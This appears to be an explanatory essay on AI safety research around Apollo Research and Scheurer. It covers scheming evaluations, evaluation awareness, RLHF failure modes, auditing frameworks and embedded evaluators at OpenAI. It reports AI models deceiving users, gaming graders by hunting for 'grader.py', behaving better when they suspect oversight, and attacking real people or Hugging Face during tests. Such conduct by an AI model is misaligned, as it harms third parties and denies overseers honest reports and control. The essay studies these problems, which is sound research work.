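*Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways* reports that Scheurer co-led evaluations of six leading models with Alexander Meinke and Bronson Schoen in 2024. Apollo Research found several of the models capable of scheming when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Apollo's work with OpenAI in 2025 partly answered the complaint about single scenarios. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, the two companies tested models in dozens of situations. They counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, which they could measure without first establishing a model's goals. They found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

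Testing models in more scenarios does not explain why they behave as they do. Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (January 2026) argued that any one instance of scheming can have many causes. Larger-scale training might remove some of these causes and strengthen others. Without knowing which, developers can't tell whether a problem in today's models will fade or grow. Apollo wanted to find out whether scheming follows scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the amount of training and the resulting behaviour.

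By May 2026 Apollo Research had made evaluations its "second priority", behind studying how scheming arises. Its main reason was that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." The company wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. It suspects that reinforcement learning on long tasks may push models towards subtle deception and rule-breaking, and is studying whether more of this training makes the problem worse.

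The insider-trading study shows why the change makes sense. Scheurer and his colleagues learned a good deal about which parts of a prompt led GPT-4 to deceive, but they could not vary its training. They therefore could not tell what in that training had made the model susceptible to pressure, or whether later models would be susceptible too.

Apollo still runs evaluations, which it needs to tell patterns that recur across models from the quirks of a single one, and to suggest hypotheses about training. Hobbhahn also continues to bring the subject to politicians, now in person, and in September 2026 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. His account of the hearing, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), describes scheming models as ones that knowingly deceive humans "to pursue their own goals". The 2023 study can't support that description, because GPT-4's goal came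 from the prompt. He also warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading.

### Models that suspect a test

One reason for that warning is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has found that models appear more aligned when they reason about oversight. A good result may therefore depend on the model's reasoning that it might be watched, and be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Apollo fears that enough reinforcement learning could teach capable models to game oversight routinely.

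Oversight also matters after a model's release. UK AISI argues in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is increasingly critical because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

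A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often its models act on it by examining their internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. According to the forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found these signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Readers of its safety results therefore can't tell how far to discount them.

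In 2025 Summerfield and colleagues doubted that "evaluation awareness" was the right name for what researchers were finding. In the experiment they criticised, researchers asked models whether a transcript came from a test. Summerfield and colleagues argued that a model could answer correctly without applying the idea of a test to its own situation, just as an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its computer is. This objection applies less to the newer figures because they concern models that are themselves being tested.

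A security incident in July 2026 is a strong argument against giving bad behaviour less weight when the model thought nobody could get hurt. During a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

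Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model may mistake a real situation for fiction, which weakens the argument that GPT-4 was only role-playing when it traded on insider information.

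## Papers on the limits of human feedback and on auditing AI

Scheurer is also one of many authors on three papers that argue from existing studies and concepts rather than new experiments. One surveys what can go wrong with RLHF. The other two are about auditing, or how to check an AI system whose training may not have made it safe. Other people led all three papers, so the arguments are the groups' rather than his in particular.

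### What can go wrong with RLHF

Stephen Casper and Xander Davies led the 2023 survey of RLHF, and Scheurer was one of 25 others who helped plan and write it. Casper and colleagues list 23 problems and sort most of them by whether they arise in the feedback people give, the reward model or the trained model. They also call each problem tractable or fundamental. Developers could deal with a tractable problem by improving RLHF, but to overcome a fundamental one they would need a method that is no longer RLHF.

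| Where it arises | A tractable problem | A fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Raters make careless mistakes | Raters cannot judge very difficult work well |
| Reward model | Checking a reward model is difficult and expensive | One reward model cannot represent people who disagree |
| Trained model | Its outputs become less varied | It can learn the wrong goal even from correct scores |

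Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched flat images of a robot hand learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the raters couldn't tell this from reaching for it. They consider this problem tractable because developers can give raters more information. But more information doesn't always help. In another study, people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries still missed over half of the critical errors.

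Casper and colleagues don't apply the labels very consistently. They call careless mistakes tractable, though nobody can eliminate them, and a reward model's errors on unfamiliar cases fundamental, though better sampling would reduce them. They admit that the distinction is soft. They also describe the problem of representing people who disagree as a limit on AI alignment in general, so replacing RLHF wouldn't solve it.

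One fundamental problem is the trade-off between quick votes and richer feedback, which Scheurer had studied at New York University. Suppose a chatbot can give two kinds of advice about a wine stain. Raters always value advice A at 1. They value advice B at 10 when they notice its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise.

- B's average value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times that of A.
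- In a direct comparison, a rater prefers A whenever B's merit goes unnoticed, so A wins 60% of the votes.

Developers usually train a reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts how people will vote. Here it would learn to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and finetuning would then push the chatbot towards A. A vote records which answer is better but not by how much, so the votes would be the same even if raters valued B at 1,000 whenever they noticed its merit.

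Asking raters for a number would solve this case, because the ratings for B would average 4. But people find numbers harder to give than votes, and different raters use them differently. A written comment can convey more than a number, unless its writer also missed B's merit. However, Scheurer's annotators needed about three times as long to write a comment as to vote. Casper and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable because richer feedback takes more effort.

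Casper and colleagues nevertheless place ILF outside RLHF, because they define RLHF as always including a reward model, whereas ILF finetunes a model directly on its refinements. They list Scheurer's papers under methods that replace reinforcement learning with supervised learning, but they don't argue that ILF escapes the problems on their list. Developers could also use comments to train a reward model, which would count as RLHF, but Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet done this with large language models. That is now out of date, since Ye and Benton trained reward models on written assessments in 2026.

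### Gaming the ratings

Casper and colleagues also consider it a fundamental problem that a model can earn good ratings by misleading people. A developer who checks the finished model by asking people to rate it may not notice, because the check relies on human approval, just as training did.

The evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people was patchy in 2023. Casper and colleagues pointed to models that sounded confident when they were wrong or that flattered their users, but wrote that it was unclear how much of the flattery RLHF caused.

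Later work supports the broader claim that models learn to satisfy whatever scores them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models had reasoned about "what the grader wants" and searched for files with names like "grader.py". OpenAI found that this kind of reasoning, about the test or the overseer instead of the task, increased as it trained o3 and newer models.

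However, these findings are good evidence that models learn to game a score, but weaker evidence that RLHF teaches them to fool people, because "grader.py" is a program rather than a human rater. The training that OpenAI studied was also meant to improve the models' capabilities, while the survey was about training on human ratings.

Casper and colleagues were cautious about using AI to help raters, because someone must first make sure that the AI is itself aligned. Researchers have since come to rely heavily on model-written critiques, which makes this worry more pressing.

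The survey recommends combining several safeguards with different weaknesses, so that one may catch what another misses. It also asks companies to disclose how they chose their raters, how they trained and tested the reward model, and what their audits found. Companies could share the most sensitive details privately with auditors.

### A framework for auditing AI

In Apollo's 2023 paper *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Lee Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues start from the harm an AI system might do and work backwards through its causes. Sharkey conceived and drafted the framework, and Scheurer supplied technical commentary and references.

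Auditors can look for problems at every stage that leads to an AI system's effects. Those effects depend on the system's behaviour, which depends on its abilities, inclinations and affordances. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Its abilities and inclinations come from the internal algorithms it has learned, which depend on its training data and how much computing power the developers used. All of this is influenced by the developers' decisions about training, security and release, which in turn depend on the company's incentives and the laws it must obey.

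Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a system can be capable of something:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do if it had any affordances whatsoever.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it is able to obtain from its present position.

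Suppose GPT-4 cannot add two six-digit numbers, so addition is not among its contextual capabilities. If it can browse the web, it can find an online calculator, which makes addition a reachable capability. Without the browser, addition is no longer reachable, but it remains an absolute capability because the model itself hasn't changed.

The distinction matters more for dangerous abilities. A model that can only exchange messages with researchers through a single terminal has few contextual capabilities. If it can persuade one of them to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities are much greater. An auditor who tests only what the model can do from the terminal will underestimate the risk.

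One successful attempt proves that a model can do something, but a single scenario like the one in the insider-trading study can't measure how inclined the model is to do it. For that, an evaluator needs a representative sample of situations.

Sharkey and colleagues propose five kinds of audit:

| Audit | What the auditors examine |
|---|---|
| AI system evaluation | What the system can do and tends to do, during training as well as afterwards |
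| Security | Whether someone could steal the system, or whether it could copy itself elsewhere |
| Deployment | Who will get access to the system, when, and to which functions |
| Training design | The plan for a training run, before it begins |
| Governance | Whether the developer's structure and incentives favour safety |

One of Sharkey and colleagues' main recommendations is to audit any proposed change in a system's affordances, including a wider release, a new software tool or the removal of a safeguard. Earlier frameworks put more weight on the distinction between training a model and deploying it. They think this distinction matters only because deployment usually brings more affordances. A model that learns from live conversations, for example, can affect people while still in training.

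Sharkey and colleagues emphasise safety over cost, political viability and current technological barriers, but say all their proposals "could and should be implemented in practice". The obvious objection is that the recommendation on affordances would require a huge number of audits, because a company that runs AI agents may constantly add tools and adjust safeguards. Examining every change properly would slow the company down a great deal, while rushed audits could become a formality. Sharkey and colleagues want auditing to be proportional to a system's capabilities and affordances, but someone would still have to decide which changes are trivial.

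UK AISI suggests retesting a system more selectively, when evaluators expect the risk to have risen enough to matter. Its examples include giving a model web search or letting customers finetune it. UK AISI would also retest after outside developments, such as new research that lets users get more out of an existing model. An audit that begins only when the developer proposes a change would miss these outside developments.

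Reachable capabilities are also hard to audit, because an auditor has to predict what a system could obtain and what it could then do. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests can't show that a system lacks a capability, and that research into models' internal workings was then at an early stage.

The political obstacles are at least as large. The framework calls for military-grade security, official approval of the riskiest training runs and controls on publishing research that would make AI more capable. Companies are unlikely to accept all of this voluntarily, and the publication controls would restrict independent scientists too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, favors a smaller role for outsiders. It says their assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them, since internal teams know their own systems best. Sharkey and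 colleagues also want internal audits, but argue that external ones are needed to keep auditors' incentives in line with the public interest.

### Looking beyond inputs and outputs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. Casper and Carson Ezell were the central writers. Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Sharkey worked mainly on the limits of testing inputs and outputs, interpretability and the discussion.

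With *black-box* access, auditors can send inputs to a system and read the outputs. With *white-box* access, they can also examine its internal activity and finetune it. The paper adds *outside-the-box* access to information such as training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. As far as the public knew in early 2024, external audits of the leading models had been mostly black-box.

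The paper illustrates the difference with an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers in many conversations, but even if none shows pandering, the next one might. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier could use that activity to distinguish the two groups, the model would have no basis for answering them differently. This would be much stronger evidence, although in practice a classifier might fail because it was not good enough. Casper, Ezell and colleagues accept that such methods are still imperfect.

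White-box access also lets auditors finetune the model, which helps them find abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Finetuning on a few harmful examples can bring these abilities back. Outside-the-box access saves effort, because auditors who know what the company has already tested can focus on something else.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it makes the public trust a system that doesn't deserve it. They want auditors to disclose how much access they had to the system.

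A more serious objection is that auditors could leak a company's secrets or the model itself. The paper proposes confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors, secure rooms on the company's premises, and software that would let auditors run their analyses without copying the model. It compares the on-site option to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Nobody had yet designed auditing software that was both flexible and secure enough.

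Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators may also need to keep their test questions from the developer, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass without fixing the underlying fault. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss safeguards for remote evaluations that would protect both sides.

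Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit auditors' access, and that black-box audits might become the norm. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy think tank IAPS, says that Apollo, the evaluator METR and the US government's testing centre all lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and Apollo Research (2026) gave this in May as a reason for evaluators to have white-box access.

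### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators gained greater access in the autumn of 2026, though no law required it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and details of the attack alarmed the field. Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

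Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements. Outside evaluators had often tested models only shortly before release, which Apollo argues could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. A late test also reveals little about the company's own monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognise it as a test. Apollo cites the 2024 paper as an earlier argument for this view, though that paper dealt mainly with how deeply auditors could examine a model and less with when. The Hugging Face incident also supports Sharkey and colleagues' 2023 point that a system with enough affordances can be dangerous before deployment.

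Embedding could also ease the conflict over secrets. Apollo Research suggests that an independent evaluator could examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. The public would have to trust that conclusion, so the evaluator's independence and freedom to publish would be very important.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. The terms appear in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who quotes four claims that Apollo will assess:

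1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training, along with relevant training data and monitoring records. This access is much closer than black-box testing to what the 2024 paper recommended. The third claim will still be hard to establish, because a search that finds no subversion may have missed it. The fourth claim bears directly on how informative such a search is.

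Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

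Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a narrower arrangement. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce is taking no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, even though Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise while models are in use only inside the company.

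Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn of problems nobody had thought to mention. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

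Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but he thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom within its scope and can set its own priorities in looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

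More access would not determine what happens when an evaluator finds something alarming. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Sharkey and colleagues had gone further in 2023, writing that testing for danger has little purpose without an enforceable plan for what follows, such as a pause in training. The terms Transluce has published contain no such plan. Under them, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does get an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings, and Transluce can take its concerns directly to the committee.
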